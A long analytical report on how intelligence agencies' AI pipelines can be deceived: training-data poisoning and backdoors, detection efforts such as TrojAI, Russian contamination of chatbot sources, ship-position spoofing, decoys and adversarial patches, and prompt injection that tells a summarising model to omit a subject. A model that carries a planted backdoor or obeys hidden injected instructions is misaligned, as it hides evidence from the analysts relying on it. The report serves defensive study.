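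Targeted audits of discarded items work better than random ones. Reading 1,000 random discards at two minutes each takes 33 hours, for that 0.4% chance. Auditors could read items that scored just below the threshold, where ordinary misses are likely to be. They would find launchers that were slightly blurred, but perhaps not tanks under freight covers, which might score as low as any other freight. For those, it makes more sense to give an analyst every image from one rail yard for one day, then switch to another yard the next. If the important items cluster, she will probably find several or none. The drawback is that an experienced analyst will spend most of her days finding nothing, and a manager under pressure will want her back on the alerts.

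The third defence is to reserve some collection for places that have produced no alerts. In the two-region example, planners could set aside 20 of the 100 images and divide them equally, so that the south never got fewer than ten. Those ten would contain one important item on an average day. But if they go through the same classifier, analysts will see it only about one day in three, so people, or at least a different model, need to look at the reserved images. Reserving collection also takes 20 images a day away from known threats, and if one of those threats then surprises the government, officials will have to justify having used the satellite elsewhere.

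The measure that helped in 1962 took much less effort. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the photo-interpretation centre, asked his staff to map the parts of Cuba that aircraft had photographed since early September. Lundahl recalled that McCone "nearly came out of his chair" when he saw the map. McCone took it with him to press for wider flights. By then, agent and refugee reports had pointed to San Cristóbal, and the flight that found the missiles followed within two weeks. An AI pipeline could report its coverage in the same way with every summary. For example, "No armour detected at any yard" would become "no armour detected at four yards; cloud covered the other eight".

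## Poisoned training data and contaminated sources

The rail-yard classifier failed by accident, but a rival could try to cause the same failure through data poisoning, which means altering the data a model learns from so that it behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose the agency pays a contractor to label pictures of freight wagons, and one of the contractor's staff works for the neighbour. If he labels several hundred covered tanks as timber, the classifier may learn to do the same.

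Poisoning changes a model before it is used, so the error remains until someone retrains or replaces the model. Spoofing feeds false signals to a sensor or model while it is in use. It leaves the model unchanged, so the error ends when the false signal does.

Poisoning also differs from ordinary bad data because it is deliberate. A tired labeller may also mistake tanks for timber, but his mistakes are random and largely average out. Models tolerate a great deal of random label error, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), but a tiny number of deliberate errors in the same direction can cause a targeted mistake.

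False material can also enter a system through retrieval. Many AI tools search the web or a document store when someone asks a question, then write an answer from what they find. A false page in the search results can distort the answer even if the model's training data were clean.

### How a backdoor passes a test

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. This makes it harder to detect than a general decline in the model's performance, which would probably be noticed. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers such as faint patterns in images, particular words and a style of writing.

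Backdoors leave normal test scores intact because the poisoned training examples share a feature, called the trigger, that the clean ones lack. A large model can get both groups right by learning the normal rule plus an exception that applies only when the trigger is present. Extending the exception to other inputs would increase the model's error on the clean examples, so training discourages that. If an agency then tests the model on 10,000 images without the trigger, the exception never applies, and the model can score as well as one without a backdoor. Even if ten of the images contained the trigger and the model got them all wrong, its score would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

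Researchers first showed this with image classifiers, in an experiment called BadNets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models did well on test data but mislabelled a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared. The backdoor could also persist after engineers adapted the model to a new task. An agency that builds on someone else's model could therefore inherit a backdoor even if all its own data were clean.

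### The 250-document study

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which was reassuring because even a small percentage of a modern dataset is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

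The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received more text, as is normal. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

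The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the successful backdoors produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked in the largest models even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

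Souly and colleagues also trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another experiment, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a general model to a particular job. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the backdoor worked, and the poisoning did not affect the model's ordinary abilities.

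These are laboratory results, and people often overstate them. The trade publication ExecutiveGov, in *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, writes that 250 documents can put a backdoor into a language model "of any size", but the study only tested models up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. The number is also not fixed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that companies give a model before release, and they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

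More importantly for intelligence work, a rival trying to deceive analysts needs the model to produce a fluent summary with one thing wrong, not gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about data theft: the 250-document study makes poisoning more plausible, but does not prove that so few documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model.

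Some evidence suggests that poisoning can also affect subtler behaviours. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training data, and the manipulated beliefs measurably survived later training. In Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as their 250 poisoned documents contained. Planting a false belief may take much less, but neither experiment establishes the minimum.

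### Getting false material into a dataset

Researchers had studied for years what poisoned data could do before Carlini and colleagues asked, in 2023, how an attacker would get it into a dataset. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever uses one downloads the pictures later. If a web domain has lapsed in the meantime, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

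The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and left the public version unchanged. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. They also showed that Wikipedia was exposed to poisoning. Its editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but many datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot taken before a false edit is reversed preserves it.

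Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the lapsed-domain method and found none. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which compare a digital fingerprint of each downloaded file with the original. These checks also reject pictures that a website has harmlessly resized. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints.

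Work in 2026 has moved on to the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. It examines how much of the text that outsiders can add to ordinary websites survives crawling and filtering. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), follow-up studies have found that planted content can get into realistic collections of web text, and that the trigger need not appear there. A company that searched its data for a suspicious phrase might therefore find nothing.

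Filtering still makes the attack harder. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to spoil commercial models by publishing misleading material, and notes that companies clean their data well before training. The article suggests that specialised systems in government, banks and hospitals may be easier targets because they often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. That is plausible for a classifier trained on a few thousand images of launchers, although a classified dataset is much harder for an outsider to reach than a public web page.

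Classification gives less protection to language models. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a model, ChatDIA, on a top-secret network. The Pentagon also offers its staff commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform. Commercial models learn largely from public text, so disconnecting one from the internet stops it from retrieving false pages but doesn't undo what it learned from any in its training data.

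### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to fill AI systems with false material comes from Pravda, a network of about 150 websites run from Moscow. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, inferred that the network was aimed at chatbots and warned of "LLM grooming", which means publishing material in bulk in the hope that language models will absorb it.

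In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit that appeared to confirm this. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources, according to Nukta.

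A study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that October found much less disinformation. The study tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Of the answers, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025).

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. All of NewsGuard's questions concerned false claims that the network was known to have spread, while the later study mixed some of NewsGuard's prompts with others. Such a mix can lower the overall rate considerably. A chatbot that repeated a falsehood in a third of its answers about the network's stories, and in no others, would have an overall rate of 5% if 15% of the questions concerned those stories. The two audits also tested different sets of chatbots, and the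 8% figure counts references to websites, whether or not the answer repeated their claims.

Timing may explain some of the rest. One of NewsGuard's questions was whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to the Harvard study (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), shows no references to Pravda sites in the answers to this question. When the UTS writer informally tried the same question, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claim false and linked to fact-checkers. Fact-checks published since the story first spread may have pushed the Pravda pages out of the search results.

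Neither figure shows that Russia has poisoned a model's training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article has most likely found it in a search, and Sadeghi and Blachez describe the target as "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that the network's content enters training data, but an audit of answers cannot establish that.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to "data voids" rather than manipulation. A data void is a subject with little reliable material, so whatever exists dominates the search results. A warning analyst is more likely to run into one than someone who asks a chatbot about a famous politician, because the analyst may need to know why a road near a small garrison town has closed. Fact-checkers rarely cover such events, and a few planted pages might be the only material available. Lawfare describes how a false story that has spread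 through enough fringe outlets can fill such a gap, so that AI search tools repeat it even if nobody was targeting them.

The origin of a claim can also be lost when other sources repeat it. DFRLab found in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia contributors have used Pravda sites as sources, and that answers from popular chatbots have included the network's material without mentioning the link to Russia. An agency could easily block 150 websites, but that would not remove the same claim from a Wikipedia article.

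### From a planted document to a missed warning

A rival that plans to assemble an invasion force at an obscure railway junction in 18 months could publish web pages that describe military trains there as part of an annual exercise. If an AI company trained its next model on those pages, the model could learn to associate the junction with exercises. An intelligence agency might then use the model to summarise foreign social media. When residents started posting about trains full of artillery, the model could summarise the posts as "exercise traffic at the usual level", and the analyst would move on without issuing a warning.

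For the plan to work, all of the following must be true.

| Condition | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The company collects the pages and its filters let them through | Possible, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |
| There are enough pages to teach the model this habit | Shown for gibberish by Souly and colleagues; unknown for a slight slant |
| The habit survives later training | Sometimes, in the experiment that Reese and colleagues describe |
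| The agency uses this model or one derived from it | The rival can only guess |
| The agency's tests and scans miss the habit | Likely if no test mentions the junction |
| Residents' posts are worded in a way that sets it off | Outside the rival's control |
| The analyst relies on the summary and does not open the posts | Depends on workload and habit |
| Satellite images, intercepts and agents do not correct the error | Hard to arrange for a large force |
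| Leaders would have acted on an accurate report | Not always, as with Yugoslavia in 1990 |

If each of the nine conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all nine holding would be about 4%. The real chance could be higher because some of them tend to occur together. For example, an agency too short of staff to read the original posts may also lack the staff to test its model properly. But the rival cannot check whether the poison worked inside a classified system. A careful general would not rely on it when planning an invasion, but might well approve it as an inexpensive addition to other deception.

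Contaminating retrieval is simpler. The rival publishes the pages just before the build-up and needs the agency's search tool to return them. It no longer matters which model the agency uses, how many pages it takes to train one, or whether the habit survives. On the same invented odds, the six remaining conditions would all hold about 12% of the time. The rival also gets quicker feedback, because it can put the same question to a public chatbot and see the answer. But an analyst who looks up the summary's sources can still find the pages and their dates.

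### How well detection works

The largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors. The focus on finished models made sense because agencies often get models from outside and cannot inspect the training data.

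The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and works best on small models for which the detector has clean and poisoned examples to compare, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably more successful in the programme's later rounds, but it needs far more computing power.

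In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. But the evaluators had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. That is a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question-answering models most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

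Reese and colleagues point out that a weak backdoor may be enough for some attackers, for example if the trigger will appear many times in the model's input. It would be less useful for hiding a mobilisation, because if 20 posts describe the trains and the backdoor suppresses each one half the time, about ten will still get through.

Clean models also set off false alarms, because they can learn accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans and note that an attacker might exploit them as well. The distinction may not matter much to an agency, since either kind of flaw could make a model miss a launcher. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, so an agency that finds one may have to discard the model. The programme also did not cover speech models or language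 models with more than about seven billion parameters, which leaves out much of what agencies now use.

More recent detection methods show a similar pattern. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a technique that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, without running the models. When the researchers acted as an attacker who knew about the technique, it failed in all 16 cases. Another scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, lets a suspect model write freely in the hope that it will reproduce its memorised trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, not by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the franchise. The junction's backdoor would probably be similarly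 hard to find, because many different posts could trigger it.

Since scanning is unreliable, Reese and colleagues recommend combining it with careful data sourcing, records of each model's provenance and monitoring while the model is in use. For retrieval, the most useful measure may be to show the analyst where each claim came from and when the source page first appeared. She should be suspicious of a claim sourced to ten local news sites that all came online last month, even if the summary reads well.

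### Known cases

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an intelligence system was poisoned. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The closest real cases they cite, neither of which involved an intelligence agency, are attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter by gradually shifting what it treats as spam, and a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of its models.

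*The Data Is the Target*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that the US military almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to intercepted signals and open sources. The article presents the incident as an example of the risk of mixing such data, but does not claim that anyone planted false information.

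The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that poisoning has not happened than it would be in civilian life. Lievisse Adriaanse's thesis on attacks against automated intelligence work, *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (2024), notes that much of the relevant data is classified. An agency that found a backdoor would also have good reasons to keep it secret, and a well-made backdoor might go unnoticed. Still, the public evidence for poisoned training data comes almost entirely from laboratories, while researchers have repeatedly observed contaminated sources in the answers of public chatbots.

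## Spoofed signals and deception aimed at machines

A rival that cannot reach a model's training data can still control some of its input in use. It can broadcast a false position for a ship, lay tyres along a bomber's wings or publish a picture showing troops where there were none. States misled each other's intelligence services long before AI, and the theory scholars built from those cases still explains much of what a rival might do to an AI pipeline.

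### Confusion and false certainty

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA's research office, defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. In this account, deception succeeds only if it changes what the victim believes and then what the victim does, in a way that benefits the deceiver.

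Deception can work by increasing ambiguity or by misleading. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the victim more possibilities than he can prepare for. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, other parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans. Misleading deception makes the victim believe one false possibility. Germany could not hide the army it massed on the Soviet border in 1941, so it passed the build-up off as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. It also played on Stalin's belief that Hitler would send an ultimatum before attacking. Barton Whaley, who wrote a history of the episode, concluded that the deception made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

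An invented example shows why an attacker gains more by making a defender confident in the wrong answer than by making it unsure. A defender spreads 20 divisions across five beaches in proportion to how likely a landing seems at each. If its intelligence leads it to give the correct beach a 60% chance, the attacker meets 12 divisions. If deception makes all five beaches look equally likely, the attacker meets four. If deception leads the defender to give one wrong beach an 80% chance and each of the others 5%, the attacker meets one.

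Misleading deception is also harder to achieve, because prudent commanders rarely base all their plans on one forecast. Even when it fails, it often helps the attacker by confusing the victim. FAS's *Military Deception* (2019) reports that the US Army used the same two categories in its 2019 manual.

Deception is common, though perhaps less so than people used to think. *Military Deception in Focus* found deception in 30–53% of operations in a random sample of 40 historical battles, while earlier estimates exceeded 80%. An analyst who assumed deception in every operation would be wrong about half the time or more.

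### When a model looks first

Daniel and colleagues describe the victim of deception as an organisation in which some people collect signals, others evaluate them, and gatekeepers decide what reaches the leaders. In an AI pipeline, a classifier does much of the gatekeeping, so a deceiver may only have to fool the classifier.

The classifier may also be easier to fool with changes that a person would see through. An analyst recognises a bomber by its shape and knows that a bomber with tyres on it is still a bomber. A classifier may rely instead on the texture of a wing or the colour of the tarmac, which a deceiver can alter without hiding the features an analyst uses to recognise the aircraft.

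Thresholds can also turn doubt into false certainty, so a rival can hide a tank just by lowering the classifier's score below the cutoff. Suppose a camouflage net lowers a tank's score from 0.95 to 0.45, and the threshold is 0.5. An analyst who saw the image would probably write "possible tank" and ask for another picture. But the classifier discards the image, as it would a picture of an empty field, and the minister reads in the daily summary that there are no tanks.

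The other large change is that a rival can now test a deception on a stand-in for its target before using it. Wartime planners trying to deceive the German staff could learn whether a story was working only after the deception had begun, from feedback such as troop movements. A rival trying to fool an image classifier can train a similar one on public images, test a thousand camouflage designs on it overnight and keep the one with the lowest detection score. Models that learned the same task from similar pictures often rely on similar features, so a trick that works on one has some chance of working on another. It may still fail, because the rival doesn't know the agency's detection threshold, what sensors it uses or when it last retrained its classifier.

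### Ships that were not there

The best evidence of spoofing in live data comes from ship tracking. Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to help prevent collisions. Receivers on shore and in orbit pick up the broadcasts, and companies sell the resulting tracks. A fusion system could use these tracks to establish a navy's pattern of life.

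In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found that someone was creating false tracks for warships. As he recounts in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the first clue was a group of yachts hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, apparently picked up by shore antennas with a range of about 60 miles. The yachts came from a website that ran simulated races, and someone had fed their positions into a public tracking service. In February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false.

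The Swedish tracks looked genuine on a map, but the messages behind them shared a technical pattern that distinguished them from real broadcasts. Bergman searched for the same pattern elsewhere and found suspect tracks for nearly 100 American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. He checked 15 of the ships against European satellite images taken at the times of the suspect tracks. None was where its suspect track placed it, but they did appear in images that coincided with their ordinary tracks. One image that should have contained a 100-metre American survey ship instead showed two fishing trawlers about a third of that length.

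Some of the false tracks showed provocations. An American destroyer, the USS Roosevelt, seemed to enter Russian waters near Kaliningrad. In June 2021 the British destroyer HMS Defender seemed to sail from Odesa to the naval base at Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a webcam showed her still in dock. Days later she did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots. A false track closer to the coast might have been believed that day. Euronews (2021) quotes a Danish naval analyst, Anders Puck Nielsen, who suspected that the Sevastopol track was a message to the Royal Navy that Russia was ready for it. If so, whoever faked the track may not have cared whether anyone believed it.

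Global Fishing Watch does not know who made the tracks or how they entered the data. The tracks count at most as near misses. They reached services that people rely on and an outsider caught them, but nothing shows that a government acted on one. They also show that a feature no human reader looks at can help the defender as well as the deceiver. But Bergman's search could find only fakes with the same pattern as the Swedish ones, and a forger who learns that such a pattern exists can try to remove it.

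### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

False positions have since become far more common. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports that a ship-tracking company counted fewer than 200 spoofing incidents a day between 2022 and mid-2024, but regularly more than 400 by 2026. In about 70% of the incidents it recorded, ships broadcast a fixed false location. The company sells tracking services, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but other sources also describe a steep rise.

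Many of the newer cases begin with GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits imitation satellite signals that make a ship's receiver calculate the wrong position. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* explains that the ship's AIS beacon takes its position from the same receiver, so it broadcasts the error. An experienced crew may realise what has happened when the chart shows them on dry land, but an analyst far away receives a report with the ship's real identity and a false location. Crews don't always cope either. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position jumped far to the south, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*.

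During the Iran war, this happened to much of the ship traffic in the Gulf at once. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* counts more than 1,650 ships with disrupted navigation or tracking signals on 7 March 2026. Three days later, Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) described false tracks running in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. A system trained to detect convoys might well have classified these tracks as one.

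Much of this was probably done for reasons other than fooling analysts. Lloyd's List quotes an expert who thought that Iran was trying to deny use of the strait and that its neighbours had turned on their drone defences. Chatham House's *Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz is spilling into the Indian Ocean* (2026) reports that several Gulf states were jamming GPS to disrupt guided missiles. The activity still affected outside observers in the same way as ambiguity-increasing deception.

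Ships could exploit the confusion to hide. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026) describes tankers that broadcast the identity numbers of ships scrapped years earlier. It also cites Windward's count for 21 April, when only 74 of the 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas were transmitting AIS signals. A model that learned the port's traffic from AIS alone would have missed three-quarters of the vessels.

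Bergman told the Taipei Times (2022) that ship operators who falsify their positions only draw attention to themselves. That is true when false positions are rare. If 20 of the 1,650 affected ships had been faking their positions on purpose, an investigator checking affected ships at random would have found about one of them for every 83 ships.

Even an obviously fake signal can hide a ship's location. *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (FleetLeaks, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop transmitted positions near the Bosporus and about 800 kilometres away at the same time. FleetLeaks analysts think such ships are now trying to evade Ukrainian drones as well as sanctions. Software can easily detect the contradiction, but that doesn't reveal which position is true, if either is.

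### Tyres, decoys and printed patterns

A rival can also change an object's appearance instead of spoofing its signals. In the autumn of 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 airbase with tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres gave physical protection against drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as an example of how to defeat image recognition. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats her remark as confirmation that Russia meant to confuse missiles that compare the image of a target with stored pictures.

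Moore gave no figures, and an earlier article, The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, says that nobody knew how well the method worked. Evidence from another base, Olenya, doesn't show whether it worked either. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of the bombers there. After Ukraine's drone attack of 1 June 2025, radar images showed four destroyed bombers of the same type at the base, according to Janes (2025). But Janes does not mention whether those four carried tyres, and it describes the weapons as first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by camera. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports that, according to Ukraine's security service, drones that lost their signal continued with the help of AI, so software may have guided some strikes and people the rest.

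A disguise that doesn't fool people can still matter in intelligence work if it stops a model from flagging an image for them to review. Journalists recognised the tyre-covered bombers in commercial satellite pictures, but a triage model that failed to recognise them might never have passed those pictures to anyone.

Moore was more concerned with how fast each side could adapt. If engineers need six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users in the field to label new pictures and retrain models themselves. If retraining took a week and the enemy changed its covers once a month, the model would be out of date about a quarter of the time, but with a six-month delay it would always be out of date.

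Decoys produce false positives. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside the real ones. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because algorithms would soon discount it. He thought a decoy now had to imitate an aircraft's signature and pattern of life. An agency that tracks more features therefore makes decoys more expensive, but it also gives the deceiver a list of what to imitate.

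A more precise method is the adversarial patch, a pattern that someone designs by computer to make a detector fail. The designer needs a detector to practise on. He pastes a random pattern onto pictures of an aircraft, measures how each small change in the pattern affects the detector's score, and keeps the changes that lower it. Repeating this over many pictures gives an approximate solution to

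minimise over p: the average of s(x, p, t) across pictures x and viewing conditions t

where p is the pattern, t covers things like light and camera angle, and s is the detector's score for the aircraft with the pattern on it. Without the averaging over t, the pattern might work in one picture and fail when a cloud passes.

Editing a pattern into an image file is a poor test of whether it will fool a detector on a real airfield, because the test leaves out printing, weather and the blur of a distant camera. Size alone is a serious obstacle. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a patch one metre square fills about 11 pixels, leaving little room for a fine pattern, while a patch three metres square fills 100. Colours that fool an optical detector also have no effect on a radar image. Large, crude changes such as tyres or sheeting may work better in these conditions than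 a fine pattern, though a detector's designers can photograph them and retrain the detector.

### Invented pictures and hidden instructions

A deceiver can fabricate an image with no real object behind it. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that AI systems can now produce synthetic satellite images of military deployments that never took place. He thinks these images could fill the public sources that military planners increasingly depend on. He gives no example of a fake image that misled a military, so his warning is a forecast based on what the tools can do.

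How much harm a fake could do depends on where it enters. An agency that receives pictures straight from its own satellite is hard to fool with fakes, because a rival would have to break into the satellite, the ground station or the link between them. Pictures from social media or public tip lines lack this protection. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* cites an estimate that 260,000 Ukrainians reported Russian positions through a government app in the first month of the 2022 invasion, or more than 8,000 a day. No staff could have checked each report by hand, and an intelligence service that used software to sort them would have given the enemy a way to send false reports directly to that software.

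An agency can test a suspect picture as Bergman tested the warship tracks, by comparing it with another image of the same place at the same time. The forger's best response is to learn when satellites pass overhead and choose a time when no other image will be taken. The European radar satellites that Bergman used passed over any spot in Europe about every other day. He found no image to check the track that showed the USS Roosevelt briefly in Russian waters, and many of the other suspect tracks also fell between images.

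Krohley proposes relying more on people who can see events for themselves. That would help, but human sources can also mislead. Before Normandy, the Allies used false agent reports and simulated troop concentrations to convince Germany that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a document contains a passage written as an instruction to the model, for example to leave a subject out of its summary. When an analyst asks a model to summarise some documents, the model receives her request and the documents as one continuous text. Engineers train models to follow the request and treat the documents as material to summarise, but models can fail to apply this learned distinction. The passage can sit where a person would not notice it, while the visible text is accurate. Planted web pages that contaminate a search, by contrast,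 have to contain a false claim that an analyst could read and doubt.

In a summary used for warning, an omission is more dangerous than a false statement because it gives the analyst nothing to question, whereas a false statement can make her suspicious. An agency can reduce the risk by stripping hidden text from documents before the model reads them, denying the model any power to act on what it reads, and having a second program check that the summary includes something from every document. That check won't catch a summary that mentions a document but omits its most important paragraph.

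### A deceiver who knows the method

A careful agency might respond by barring software from reaching a conclusion until the evidence is strong. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a formal system for this. The system scores competing explanations of a set of events, partly by how well the factors in each one fit together. It accepts an explanation only if the score passes a threshold and beats the nearest incompatible rival by a set margin. In an epidemic example, the threshold was 0.70 and the margin 0.093. The three explanations scored 0.834, 0.783 and 0.764, so none led by enough, and the system listed the evidence that would separate them.

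Pareschi then considers cyber attacks by an opponent who understands the system. In mimicry, the attacker behaves like another known group, so that the defender blames and punishes the wrong one. In obfuscation, the attacker ensures that no explanation fits well, so the defender keeps waiting. In misdirection by overcommitment, the attacker finds a wrong explanation that the defender is already inclined to accept and supplies evidence for it. Pareschi regards this as the most serious of the three, because the defender's own rule for reaching conclusions then works in the attacker's favour.

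Obfuscation and overcommitment closely match the two older variants of deception. Mimicry is misleading deception about who acted. Invented scores for a military build-up illustrate the rule, with a threshold of 0.75 and a margin of 0.10.

| What the rival does | Score for "exercise" | Score for "invasion" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares to invade without deception | 0.60 | 0.85 | Invasion |
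| Obfuscates | 0.58 | 0.61 | None yet |
| Exploits overcommitment | 0.90 | 0.70 | Exercise |

Raising the threshold to 0.92 would prevent both the false conclusion in the last row and the correct one in the first. A rival who wants only to delay a decision would then have little need for deception. No threshold protects against both false conclusions and delay, and a rival who can guess the threshold can choose the kind of deception it handles worse.

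Pareschi concedes that no method can fully protect against an adversary who models it, but his system adds one useful check for familiar elements in an unfamiliar combination. An example is a build-up in which every train and radio resembles past exercises but the field hospitals arrived first. The system would withhold a conclusion in that case, even if the score for "exercise" passed the threshold. This matches how experienced analysts describe their doubts, but Pareschi demonstrates it only on stylised cases. The check also assumes that the system's library already contains the factors at work, so it would be weakest against a fundamental surprise.

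### Whether more sensors solve the problem

Many people would answer that no modern state depends on one signal. CSIS expects future wars to take place in "conditions of near transparency", with commercial satellites, phones and online data all recording the same events. A rival that fakes a ship's AIS track must also account for radar, photographs, radio intercepts and, in the case of HMS Defender, a webcam. The false warship tracks support this view fairly strongly, since satellite images contradicted the AIS data in all 15 cases that Bergman checked.

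But he could check only 15 of nearly 100 ships. More sensors help only in the areas they are covering at the time, and they help less if one source of interference affects several of them. During a GPS disturbance off California in January 2026, ships' positions, aircraft reports and ground stations all showed anomalies (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*).

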